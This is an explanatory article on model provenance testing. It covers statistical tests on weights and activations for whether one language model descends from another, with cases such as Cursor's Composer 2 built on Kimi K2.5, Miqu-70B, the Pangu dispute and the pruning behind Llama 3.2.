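# Detecting whether one AI model was derived from another, and comparing versions of a model

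## What counts as descent, and what an examiner can see

Model provenance testing is the attempt to establish which earlier neural network a given network came from, using the network itself or its behaviour as evidence. Many developers of large language models take a model that someone else has trained at great expense, train it further on their own material and release the result under a new name. The earlier model is the base model, and the later one is a derived model, meaning that it starts from the base's learned parameters, whatever its makers do to them afterwards. A related problem arises with models that a company runs on its own servers. The company can change such a model without changing its name, so customers have to find out for themselves whether they still have the one they tested.

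Cursor, which sells an AI programming tool, launched a model named Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. The launch post presented the model as Cursor's own and did not name a base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). VentureBeat reported that within hours a developer who posts as Fynn routed the tool's network traffic through a proxy server and found a model identifier containing the string "kimi-k2p5-rl" in an outgoing request. Kimi K2.5 is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which makes its parameters publicly downloadable. Cursor confirmed the connection within hours. On 20 March the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced a statement in which Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described the use as part of an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model.

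Nobody ran a forensic test in this case. The decisive clue was a label that Cursor had neglected to change. It could easily have been unavailable, because the previous model, Composer 1.5, had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor soon blocked it in Composer 2 as well. If Cursor had renamed the model before launch, outsiders would have had only its behaviour to examine.

Cursor also said that only about a quarter of the total compute behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base, and the rest went into its own training. Composer 2 is still a Kimi model by the definition above, because descent depends on where the weights started, not how far they have moved since. The law may use a different test. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its 2025 guidelines, which are not legally binding, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider in its own right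 only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. Cursor's figure implies that its own training used about three times the original model's compute, so Composer 2 would be well past that threshold.

### How one model is made from another

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on stored numbers called weights or parameters. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion of them. Before training, a network's weights are set to random values, called the initialization. Pretraining then adjusts them in many small steps over a large body of text, so that the network gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word.

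Two models trained with the same recipe on the same text, but from different random starting values, can behave much alike. Their weights will still show almost no agreement when compared position by position. One reason is that the order of the neurons inside a layer is arbitrary, so anyone can shuffle them, along with their connections, without changing the output. The random starting values largely determine which of the many equivalent arrangements training produces. Further training usually preserves that arrangement, so a fine-tuned model mostly keeps its parent's neuron order (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025, *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas*). Most tests that examine weights depend on this difference between fine-tuned and independently trained models.

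Developers have several ways of turning a base into something else, and each leaves the inherited weights in a different condition.

*Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller or more specific dataset, such as example conversations. It can change every weight, but it typically changes each one very little.

A *low-rank adapter* is a compact correction to a model's original weights, which stay fixed while the correction is trained. If W is a table of weights with d rows and k columns, the adapter is a product BA, where B has d rows and only r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the model uses W + BA in place of W. For d = k = 4,096 and r = 16, the correction contains 131,072 trainable numbers, less than one per cent of the 16.8 million in W. The developer can publish the adapter as a separate file or add it permanently into W.

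*Reinforcement learning* has the model attempt tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Cursor did this with coding tasks in simulated sessions of its own product, and updated all of the model's parameters.

*Continued pretraining* resumes next-token prediction on a large body of text, often billions of tokens. For Composer 2, Cursor used mostly code. It spent most of this stage's compute on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then extended the length to 256,000 and finished with a short round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. A test known to survive only fine-tuning might therefore not have worked on Composer 2. Cursor also added layers that predict several tokens ahead to make the model faster, and initialized them from scratch. Because a derived model can contain new parts like these, an examiner has to compare the inherited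 ones.

*Quantization* stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Going from 16 bits to 4 reduces the possible codes per weight from 65,536 to 16, so the copy is a rounded version of the original. *Pruning* removes weights, neurons or entire layers. Removing a layer complicates any method that compares the tenth layer of one model with the tenth layer of another.

A *merge* combines the weights of several models. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, a report on a tool for checking lineage, write out one common recipe. With two fine-tuned models W₁ and W₂ of the same base B, it is

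W = B + λ₁(W₁ − B) + λ₂(W₂ − B),

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much of each model's fine-tuning goes into the mixture. No further training is necessary. The result has more than one parent, so a family tree in the strict sense cannot represent it.

Finally, a developer can convert an ordinary, or dense, model, in which every token passes through all the weights, into a *mixture of experts*. In this design, a layer has many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. The developer copies one of the dense model's blocks several times to make the experts, adds a new router and continues training. The two models' files then have different shapes, which complicates the comparison in disputes such as the one over Huawei's Pangu model.

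Distillation, training a model on another model's outputs, is different from inheriting that model's weights. The student may learn a great deal from the teacher, but it takes none of the teacher's weights, so comparing the two models' weights will find no inheritance, however similar their answers are. Evidence of one relation is therefore not evidence of the other, though a seller may have reasons to conceal either.

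### Three questions, three levels of access

It is easy to run together three questions that call for different tests.

One question is whether two models share an origin. A positive answer does not mean that either model is the parent of the other. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Cursor trained Composer 2.5 from the published weights of Kimi K2.5, as it had done for Composer 2. If so, the two Composer models are siblings, and a test of shared origin should match them with each other as well as with Kimi. The examiner would need other evidence, such as release dates, to work out the order.

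Another question is whether the model behind an endpoint, the address at which a provider serves it, is the same one as before. Evidence of shared origin can't settle this. If a provider quietly replaces a model with a quantized copy to save money, the copy descends directly from the original, but the customer still receives a different model. A test for such replacements has to detect the small changes that a test of descent has to ignore.

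Model diffing addresses a further question, which is how two versions of a model differ. The examiner may already know that the versions are different and where both came from. The aim is to describe what changed, such as which abilities improved, which habits appeared, and which requests the new version refuses. A statistical test that only detects a change does not provide this description.

How much of this an examiner can settle depends on access. An examiner who has the weights can compare them number by number, and can also run the network and record its activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. Without the weights, the examiner can only send prompts. Some services return a log-probability for each token in the reply, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If a model gives the token "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the service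 reports a log-probability of about −0.105, and the examiner can detect a later shift to 0.88 from a single reply.

Other services return only text, so the examiner must estimate the same probability by asking repeatedly and counting. A hundred replies give an estimate with a standard error of 3 percentage points, which is too large to detect a change from 0.9 to 0.88. Reducing the error to half a point takes 3,600 replies. The text also depends on more than the weights. Composer 2, for example, receives a system message, tool descriptions and information about recent files along with the user's request, and any of these can change without a change to the model.

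An examiner also often has more access to one model than to the other. Anyone who suspected that Composer 2 was derived from Kimi K2.5 could download Kimi's weights but could reach Composer only through Cursor's software. Outsiders are in this position whenever a company builds a closed product on an open model, and they can't use methods that need the weights of both models.

### Who needs the answers

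Licence holders have the most obvious interest in detecting descent, because a clause covering derivative works is of little use if the licensor cannot recognise a derivative. In a note on a later Moonshot release, Willison (2026) quotes the condition that Moonshot attached to Kimi K2, the forerunner of K2.5. A product with more than 100 million monthly users or 20 million dollars in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K2". The condition also covers derivative works.

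Licence terms are sometimes lost when one model is derived from another. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. In about 15% of 320,065 parent–child links, the child had a different licence from its parent, and the changes were mostly from restrictive or commercial terms to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, which requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, was most often replaced by the Apache 2.0 and MIT licences, which contain no such provision. A changed label does not prove a breach, since the parties may have a private arrangement. The figures also cover only links that uploaders declared, so they leave out people who hide a parent on purpose.

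People who trace flaws also need the family record, because a base model's descendants may have inherited a bias or planted backdoor discovered in it, and they may well have more users. Horwitz and colleagues found that for half of the models with descendants, the descendants' combined downloads exceeded the model's own. They also found that 1,612 of the 33,870 models at the root of a family were no longer on the platform, including a popular version of the image generator Stable Diffusion to which 3,038 references still pointed.

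A test result applies to only one version of a model, which is a problem for evaluators. Composer 1.5 scored 47.9 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and Composer 2 scored 61.7. Cursor changed the name along with the model, so nobody was misled. If it had kept the name, the published results, including any safety test results, would have described a model that was no longer on offer.

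Governments have also taken an interest recently. In November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives disclosed in a report that Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*). To verify such a step, an outsider would need a way to tell what a model descends from.

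Documentation is too incomplete to establish most models' descent. Horwitz and colleagues estimated that over 60% of the graph of models on Hugging Face is unknown, mainly because uploaders do not name a parent. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, found that at least 36% of some 800,000 models had no model card, the page on which an uploader describes a model. Including models with uninformative cards raised the share to about 60%. Among the rest, a manual check of 500 cards suggested that fewer than half named the actual parent, which would leave perhaps one model in five with its immediate parent on record.

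The counts disagree on how many models have cards. Horwitz and colleagues found that over half had none, whereas Laufer and colleagues, using a later and larger snapshot, found that 67% had one. Automatic card generation may explain part of the gap, but having a card does not mean that a model's parent is stated. The 60% figure is also ageing. Bin Adil and Aamir repeat it in July 2026, when the platform had 2.9 million repositories, but they took it from Horwitz and colleagues without a new count.

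### What a match is worth

Most tests of descent produce a score, which an examiner can interpret only by comparing it with other scores. Suppose a test rates the similarity of any two models from 0 to 1, and a suspect model scores 0.70 against the base its maker is accused of copying. The examiner also compares the suspect with nine control models known to be unrelated, and gets 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.60.

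The null hypothesis, which the examiner tries to rule out, is that the suspect and the base are independent. If it is true, the base is simply a tenth unrelated model, and its score is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks. The base ranked first, which would happen by chance one time in ten, so the p-value is 0.1. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. It is not the probability that the maker is innocent, which also depends on how plausible the accusation was to begin with. With nine controls, the p-value cannot fall below 0.1, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99 controls. The controls must also be comparable with the base. If only the base shares the suspect's design or training data, it may rank first for that reason.

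The examiner turns scores into verdicts by picking a threshold. At a threshold of 0.50, one of the nine unrelated pairs (the one at 0.60) counts as related, so the false positive rate is 11%. Suppose we also have two related pairs, which score 0.55 and 0.90. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes the false positive but misses the related pair at 0.55.

The AUC measures how well the scores separate the two groups without requiring a threshold. It is the chance that a random related pair scores above a random unrelated one. There are 2 × 9 = 18 comparisons, and the related pair scores higher in all but one (0.55 against 0.60), so the AUC is 17/18, or 0.94. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

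A tool with a high AUC can still make too many false accusations, particularly when it searches for a parent among many candidates. Bin Adil and Aamir's database contains 37 base models. If a test had a false positive rate of 1% per comparison, and the errors were independent, a model unrelated to all 37 would have a 31% chance of matching at least one of them. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake such a tool can make, so they set their thresholds to avoid it, even though this means missing some real descendants.

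## Testing from the weights whether two models share a starting point

An examiner who can download both models can test whether their weights come from the same random starting values. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) developed several statistical tests for this in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. For some of them, they also proved how often the test will wrongly identify two unrelated models as related.

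The null hypothesis is that the two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂, are statistically independent. In this setup, only the initialization is random. Everything else about training, including the data, their order and the optimizer, belongs to a fixed procedure A, which turns starting weights θ⁰ into finished weights A(θ⁰). If two developers draw their starting weights separately, their models count as independent, even if both used the same recipe on the same text or one model was trained on the other's outputs.

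### Why hidden units have no natural order

The proofs depend on the fact, mentioned earlier, that the neurons of a layer can be reordered without changing the network's output. For example, suppose a network has one input x and two hidden units, which compute max(0, 2x) and max(0, 0.5x), and its output is 3 times the first unit plus 5 times the second. For x = 2, the units have the values 4 and 1, so the output is 3 × 4 + 5 × 1 = 17. If the two units are swapped along with their outgoing weights, the sum becomes 5 × 1 + 3 × 4, which is still 17.

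*The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) gives the general version. A two-layer network computes W₂σ(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights and σ applies the same function to each hidden unit separately. Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a list; Pᵀ restores the original order. Replacing W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ gives the output W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x). Since σ treats all units alike, σ(PW₁x) equals Pσ(W₁x), so the output is W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x). PᵀP cancels, which leaves the original output, W₂σ(W₁x).

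The same freedom exists in every layer of a large language model. Llama 2 7B, one of Meta's open-weight models, has 32 layers, each containing a feed-forward network with three tables of weights: a gate table G, an up table U and a down table D. The network computes D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux), where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Hidden unit i uses row i of G, row i of U and column i of D. Anyone can renumber the units in a layer without changing its output, as long as each unit's two rows and column move together, and can do so separately in each layer.

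Training preserves this symmetry. Standard initialization draws every unit's weights from the same distribution, so all numberings of the starting weights are equally likely. Each update to a unit's weights then depends on the data and the current weights, not on the unit's number. So if a developer renumbered the starting weights and trained as before, the result would be the same finished model with its units renumbered. This property is called equivariance. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) proves it for stochastic gradient descent, the basic training method, provided both runs use the same batches of data. According to Zhu and colleagues, it also holds for Adam, a widely used optimizer. Giving each unit a learning rate based on its number would break the symmetry, but there is little reason to do this.

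Dropout is a more realistic exception. It switches off some hidden units at each training step. A fixed schedule for doing this identifies the units by number, so the simplest form of the proof excludes dropout. Zhu and colleagues give a second form for random training procedures, which covers dropout as long as every unit is equally likely to be switched off. They add that language model developers now seldom use dropout.

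### Making controls out of the model itself

Reaching a p-value of 0.01 takes 99 comparable control models, and that many rarely exist. The *permutation test* instead creates controls by repeatedly copying one of the two models and randomly renumbering its units. Each copy has the same design and training data as the original because only the order of the units has changed.

The examiner first measures how similar θ₁ and θ₂ are, position by position, for example by computing the Euclidean distance between their weights in each layer and adding up the distances. The examiner then makes T renumbered copies of θ₁ and measures the similarity of each to θ₂. If k copies are at least as similar to θ₂ as the original is, the p-value is (k + 1)/(T + 1), except that ties are broken at random.

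The proof that this p-value is exact starts from the fact that renumbering θ₁'s initial weights does not change their probability distribution. Training is equivariant, so the trained model and its renumbered copies also have the same distribution. If θ₂ is independent of θ₁, it is unrelated to θ₁'s numbering, so the original is equally likely to take any rank among the T + 1 candidates. If θ₂ is a fine-tuned version of θ₁, it will normally have kept the numbering, and the original will be closer to it than any renumbered copy.

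This also explains why distillation does not cause a false alarm, even though a student's training data depend on its teacher. The teacher gives the same outputs under every numbering, so a student that starts from its own random weights cannot learn the teacher's numbering from those outputs.

The assumptions about initialization and training apply only to θ₁. A developer who knows how its own model was initialized and trained can therefore test someone else's model without trusting that person's claims about it. The two models must have the same architecture, because otherwise their weights would have no corresponding positions to compare.

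### Matching rows and checking their order

The permutation test is slow because every copy requires another pass over billions of weights. Zhu and colleagues used 99 copies, so the smallest p-value they could get was 0.01. They therefore devised a faster method, here called the *order test*, which needs no copies.

The test compares one table from each model, such as the up table U of a given layer, in which each row belongs to one hidden unit. The examiner computes the cosine similarity of every row in one table with every row in the other. Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and it is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other. A standard algorithm then pairs the rows one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. If the models are related, each row should pair with the row of the same number in the other table. If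 they are independent, the pairing is a random shuffle, by the same symmetry argument as before.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how close the pairing is to the original order. If unit i in one model pairs with unit π(i) in the other, and there are h units, it is

r = 1 − 6 Σ(π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1)).

Suppose a layer has 8 hidden units. There are 8! = 40,320 ways to pair one model's units with the other's, all equally likely if the models are independent. Only the pairing that keeps the original order gives r = 1, so an independent model scores 1 with probability 1 in 40,320. If two neighbouring units are swapped, the squared differences in position sum to 2 and r is 1 − 12/504, or about 0.976. Seven pairings have this value, so an independent model scores at least 0.976 with probability 8 in 40,320, or 1 in 5,040. Real layers are much larger. Each layer of Llama 3.2-3B has 8,192 hidden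 units, and the number of possible pairings has about 28,500 digits.

There are too many pairings to list, so Zhu and colleagues convert r into a p-value with Student's t-distribution, a standard approximation. With 8 units the approximation would be poor, giving about 1 in 60,000 for the pair of swapped neighbours, where counting gives 1 in 5,040. It improves with more units but may still be inaccurate for extremely small p-values. The reported p-values are therefore approximate, even though the uniform distribution of the pairings is exact. This does not affect the conclusions below, because the p-values for related models are hundreds of orders of magnitude smaller than any threshold an examiner might choose.

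Each layer gives a p-value. Because the units of one layer can be renumbered without affecting another layer, these p-values are independent under the null hypothesis, and Fisher's method can combine them. The method adds −2 ln p over all L layers and compares the sum with a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom. Two layers with p-values of 0.1 combine to 0.056, and weak evidence that recurs in all 32 layers of Llama 2 7B would become strong.

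The order test also works on activations. The examiner feeds the same text to both models, records the value of every hidden unit at every token, and matches the units by these values instead of by their rows of weights.

### Results on 21 public models

Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture. Six were base models trained from scratch and the rest descended from them, according to public documentation. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are related and 141 are independent. All 69 related pairs had p-values at or near the lowest the test could give, while the p-values of the independent pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected for independent models. The table shows eight of the comparisons with Llama 2 7B, where ε is 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, roughly the smallest positive number that ordinary computer arithmetic can handle.

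| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | Related? | Permutation test | Order test, weights | Order test, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B (first generation) | no | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.1 | no | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Amber | no | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | no | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | yes | 0.01 | ε | ε |
| CodeLlama 7B | yes | 0.01 | ε | ε |
| Llemma 7B | yes | 0.01 | ε | ε |
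| Orca 2 7B | yes | 0.01 | ε | ε |

Models with the same name can have different origins. Version 1.5 of the chat model Vicuna is a fine-tune of Llama 2, but version 1.1 is unrelated to Llama 2, and the tests easily tell the two apart.

Llemma, a model for mathematics, is the hardest related case in the table. Its developers started from CodeLlama, a fine-tune of Llama 2. In total, Llemma's weights had been trained on 750 billion more tokens than Llama 2's, which is 37.5% of the amount Meta used to train Llama 2. The p-value was still at ε, so the additional training evidently did not rearrange the hidden units.

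Comparing outputs worked much less well. When Zhu and colleagues measured how much the models' next-token predictions differed, CodeLlama was further from its ancestor, Llama 2, than two unrelated models, Amber and the first Llama, were. Earlier researchers had found the raw distance between weights similarly unreliable, since it is sometimes larger for related pairs than for unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the permutation test makes this measure useful by putting the distances on a common scale. A large distance between two models may still be far smaller than the distance to any shuffled copy.

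Zhu and colleagues then applied the order test to Miqu-70B, a model whose origin had attracted public interest. It came from the French company Mistral and leaked onto the internet, as Mistral's chief executive confirmed. Compared with Llama 2 70B, Miqu had a p-value of ε, while two other models of the same architecture, Llama 3.1 70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, had p-values of 0.57 and 0.54. Miqu and Llama 2 therefore share a starting point. Because Meta had published Llama 2 first, Zhu and colleagues conclude that Miqu derives from it.

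### Models that someone has shuffled or resized

The order test is easy to defeat, because someone who copies a model can renumber its hidden units afterwards. Zhu and colleagues disguised Llama 2 7B with a combination of such changes, including rotating the internal coordinates its layers use to pass information to each other. The disguised model gave the same outputs as the original, but the order test on weights returned a p-value of 0.52. Renumbering can therefore hide copying, though it can't cause the test to implicate a developer who didn't copy. One remedy is to use fingerprints that renumbering does not affect.

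Zhu and colleagues chose another test, called the *agreement test* here. Hidden unit i multiplies the output of row i of the gate table by the output of row i of the up table, so someone who shuffles the gate rows has to shuffle the up rows in the same way, or the model will stop working. The examiner runs the same text through both models and matches their hidden units twice, once by gate activations and once by up activations. Spearman's correlation then measures how well the two matchings agree, which doesn't depend on the original order of the units.

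Suppose a copyist has rearranged 8 hidden units into the order 5, 2, 8, 1, 7, 3, 6, 4. The correlation with the original order is only 0.05, so the order test finds no relationship. But if matching the units by their gate activations and matching them by their up activations both give this same order, the correlation between the two matchings is 1. This comparison also works when the models have different numbers of hidden units, because the examiner can pad the smaller set with zeros.

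The p-value is no longer exact. Renumbering a model's hidden units changes both matchings together, so the symmetry that made every pairing equally likely no longer determines how often the two matchings agree. If separately trained models tended to develop similar hidden units, with similar gate rows and similar up rows, the matchings would agree more often than chance and the test would give false positives.

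On the 141 independent pairs, the test's output was spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as a true p-value would be. It was at most ε for all 69 related pairs and at ε for the disguised copy of Llama 2. But 141 overstates the number of separate checks, because the 21 models go back to six bases, which form only 15 pairs. Thakur and Khoury (2026), who present a later method for comparing weights in *Training Leaves Traces*, point out that descendants of the same base do not count as independent samples when calibrating a test.

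Zhu and colleagues also ran a more demanding check. They trained two models with the architecture of OLMo 7B, an open research model, on the same dataset but with different random starting weights and data order. After 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens, they applied the permutation test, both forms of the order test, and the agreement test. The lowest of the 16 results was 0.027, which is unremarkable among so many. But it came from the agreement test at the last checkpoint, and that test's results had fallen at each checkpoint, from 0.81 to 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03. This decline may well be due to chance. A longer run would show whether it continues, since 18 billion tokens is less than 1% of what Llama 2 was trained on.

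To simulate a more determined attempt to hide copying, Zhu and colleagues replaced the feed-forward network in one layer of Vicuna 7B v1.5 with a randomly initialized one twice as wide. They trained the replacement to reproduce the original's outputs on random inputs, then compared it with the corresponding layer of Llama 2. They did this separately for each of the 32 layers. The p-values ranged from 10⁻¹⁷⁴ to 10⁻⁶¹⁴, except in layer 31, where the replacement reproduced the original's outputs poorly and the p-value was still 10⁻²⁶.

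The agreement test matched the replacement layers even though they had inherited no weights. This is reassuring about evasion, but it also means that a positive result is usually, not always, a sign of copied weights. The test evidently responds to two layers doing the same computation on the same internal coordinates. A student that learns only from its teacher's text has no access to those coordinates, but one trained to reproduce its teacher's internal activations might. The experiments do not include a student of the second kind.

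For models without a gate table, Zhu and colleagues use the same effect by training a small gated network to imitate each model's first feed-forward network, then comparing the two imitations. GPT-2 and a fine-tuned version of it scored 3 × 10⁻⁶¹, while GPT-2 and the original GPT scored 0.36.

Zhu and colleagues left open whether exact p-values are possible for models of different designs. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, offer a partial answer. They compare the models' embedding tables, which hold a list of n numbers for each token, using only tokens that occur in both vocabularies. They compute the rotation that best maps one table onto the other, then measure its overlap c with the nearest reordering of the coordinates. If the models are unrelated, the rotation should be random, which gives a p-value of at most about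 n! × exp(−c²/2). The factor n! accounts for searching every possible reordering.

They tested this by giving Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, a new tokenizer and a blank embedding table, and then continuing its pretraining. Here n is 896, so c has to exceed about 102 for the formula to give a p-value below 1. After 1.6 billion tokens c was 94.5, which is not significant. After 12 billion it was 326, for a p-value of about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶. The formula assumes a random rotation, but training with Adam is only roughly symmetric under rotation, while it is exactly symmetric under renumbering. These p-values therefore lack the guarantee that the order test has.

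### Finding the layers that went into Llama 3.2

The agreement test can compare any layer of one model with any layer of another, so it can show which parts of a model someone reused. Meta had announced that it made two small models, Llama 3.2-3B and Llama 3.2-1B, by pruning Llama 3.1-8B. Zhu and colleagues used the test to work out which layers Meta had kept.

Llama 3.1-8B has 32 layers and the 3B model has 28, giving 896 pairs of layers to compare. Zhu and colleagues counted a pair as a match if it scored below 10⁻⁴. If the scores behave like p-values, unrelated layers should produce about 0.09 false matches in total. All 28 layers of the 3B model matched a layer of the 8B model, in the original order. The four unmatched layers of the 8B model were 11, 17, 23 and 29, exactly six apart. One would expect this spacing if an engineer had removed layers at regular intervals, and a faulty test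 would be unlikely to produce it.

Meta had reduced each feed-forward network from 14,336 hidden units to 8,192. The matching also showed that, in the first layer, Meta kept units from throughout the original list rather than only the first 8,192.

The 1B model was harder to match, and only 13 of its 16 layers matched a layer in the 8B model. Its first six layers matched the first six of the 8B model, the next five matched layers 9, 12, 15, 18 and 21, and the last two matched the last two. No pair involving the 1B model's layers 12, 13 and 14 passed the threshold, although the spacing of the other matches suggests that they came from layers 24, 27 and 30 of the 8B model. More severe pruning, or the training that followed it, may have removed too much of the evidence.

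If the tables have the same shape, a similar search can compare individual tables within layers and find differences that a single result for the whole model would hide. Zhu and colleagues ran the order test on individual tables from the first layer of StripedHyena-Nous-7B, a hybrid model that took some of its layers from Mistral 7B. The p-value was 10⁻¹⁸⁹ for one of the attention tables, which control how tokens use information from each other, but 0.52 for the gate table and 0.72 for the up table.

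### What a rejection leaves open

Like any evidence of shared origin, rejecting independence does not show which model descended from the other. The p-value for Miqu and Llama 2 would have been just as small if Llama 2 had descended from Miqu, and only the dates rule that out.

The two models may also be siblings. Llama 3.2-1B and Llama 3.2-3B score 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰ in the agreement test, which is as decisive as the result for GPT-2 and its fine-tuned version. According to Meta, both come from Llama 3.1-8B, so neither is the parent of the other. If Llama 3.1-8B had never been published, an examiner could easily have mistaken the 1B model for a pruned copy of the 3B model.

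Two models can appear related even when neither reused the other's trained weights. Zhang and Goldstein trained four models of 291 million parameters, combining two random seeds with two datasets. A seed is the number from which a computer generates pseudorandom values, so models with the same design and seed start with identical weights. Pairs with the same seed matched clearly even when trained on different data, while pairs with different seeds showed no significant match even when trained on the same data. This confirms that the match comes from the initialization. Two teams that each train a model from scratch could therefore produce models that look related if they run the same public training code with its default seed. An examiner who finds a match between models of the same design should ask how both were initialized before calling one a copy.

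## Weight fingerprints, merged models and family trees

The order test and the agreement test both need the full weights of two models. This is practical when someone accuses one model of copying one base, since a model with 7 billion parameters is a download of about 15 GB. But an examiner with no particular base in mind would have to download about 550 GB to compare a suspect model with 37 candidates of that size. If a repository's operators want to compare all its models with each other, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models.

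A fingerprint is a much smaller set of measurements used in place of the weights. The examiner computes it once per model, stores it, and can then compare it with any number of others. In modelDNA, the lineage tool that Bin Adil and Aamir released in July 2026, a compressed fingerprint takes up about 1.5 MB, and those of all 37 base models take up 57 MB. Many fingerprints also still work after the renumbering that makes the order test fail.

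With a fingerprint, the examiner can no longer calculate an exact false positive rate. A fingerprint leaves out most of the model, so unrelated models can have similar fingerprints, and no symmetry argument shows how often this happens. The examiner has to measure how similar the fingerprints of unrelated models usually are, and the result depends on which models the examiner chooses.

### The standard-deviation curve and the Pangu dispute

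The simplest fingerprint records how widely the weights in a table are spread. It usually covers the attention tables, of which each layer has four. The query table W_q and the key table W_k determine how strongly each token draws on each of the others, while the value table W_v and the output table W_o determine what information passes between them. For a table of N weights w in layer l, the standard deviation is

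σ(l) = √(Σ(w − m)² / N),

where m is the mean weight. Repeating this for every layer gives a curve, and the examiner computes the Pearson correlation between the curves of two models. A correlation of 1 means that the curves have the same shape, whatever their height. Renumbering has no effect, because σ does not depend on the order of the weights. A copyist could still distort the curve by multiplying the query table of each layer by a different factor and dividing the key table by the same factor, which leaves the model's output unchanged.

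In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI applied this method to Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model from Huawei, and Qwen2.5-14B, a dense model from Alibaba. Bin Adil and Aamir report a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' curves. In the group's analysis, derived pairs scored above 0.9 and unrelated pairs between roughly 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that Pangu was derived from Qwen. The group's repository went offline, and the international press covered the dispute while no neutral party could rerun the analysis. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the 0.927 figure for days before anyone compared it with the scores of unrelated pairs.

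Even with that comparison, 0.927 is hard to interpret. Two curves can correlate strongly just because both rise with depth. For example, if two invented four-layer models have standard deviations of 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 1.9 and 2.0, 2.1, 2.5, 2.6, their correlation is 0.95. Real models have dozens of layers, so their curves have more room to differ. But if neighbouring layers have similar values, a curve with 40 points contains much less than 40 independent pieces of evidence.

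The choice of controls matters too. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) scored pairs of models from different developers and pairs from the same series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, which share a design and training pipeline but differ in size. With a threshold of 0.92 on their normalised version of the standard-deviation score, the two groups still overlapped substantially. High scores therefore seem to occur without inherited weights. If Huawei had followed Alibaba's published design and recipe closely but started from its own random weights, the curves might have been more alike than those of an ordinary unrelated pair. Ruling this out would require controls trained that way, because the range of 0.3 to 0.7 does not show how such models would score.

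### Cosines and products that survive a disguise

A more direct comparison writes out the weights of each model as one long list, a and b, and computes the cosine similarity

cos(a, b) = Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²).

If the models are unrelated, positive and negative products cancel and the cosine is close to zero. For lists of n independent random weights, it typically differs from zero by about 1/√n, or 0.0014 for half a million weights. Chance therefore can't explain a cosine of 0.9, though it could easily produce a correlation that high between two short curves. Bin Adil and Aamir credit HuRef, a fingerprinting method from 2024, with showing that ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback barely change the direction of this list. They found a cosine of 0.998 between Mistral 7B and a 4-bit copy of it, and 0.003 between the copy and an unrelated model of the same shape.

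Renumbering the units spoils this comparison, and so do other changes that leave the output intact. If x and y are the internal vectors of two tokens, the attention score between them is

(W_q x)ᵀ(W_k y) = xᵀ(W_qᵀW_k)y,

which depends on the two tables only through their product. Imagine that each table is a single number, with W_q = 3 and W_k = 4. A copyist can change them to 6 and 2, and the product is still 12. For full tables, the copyist can multiply W_q by an invertible matrix P and W_k by (Pᵀ)⁻¹. The new product is W_qᵀPᵀ(Pᵀ)⁻¹W_k, in which the two middle factors cancel. (P also has to be compatible with the way the model encodes the positions of tokens, which restricts its form.) The value and output tables allow a similar change, with CW_v and W_oC⁻¹ in place of W_v and W_o, and the product W_oW_v stays the same.

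HuRef builds its fingerprint from products of weight matrices that such disguises leave unchanged, but long training changes these products. In *AWM*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that after 5.5 trillion tokens of continued pretraining, Qwen2.5-Coder's HuRef score against its own base model was typical of unrelated models.

### Singular values

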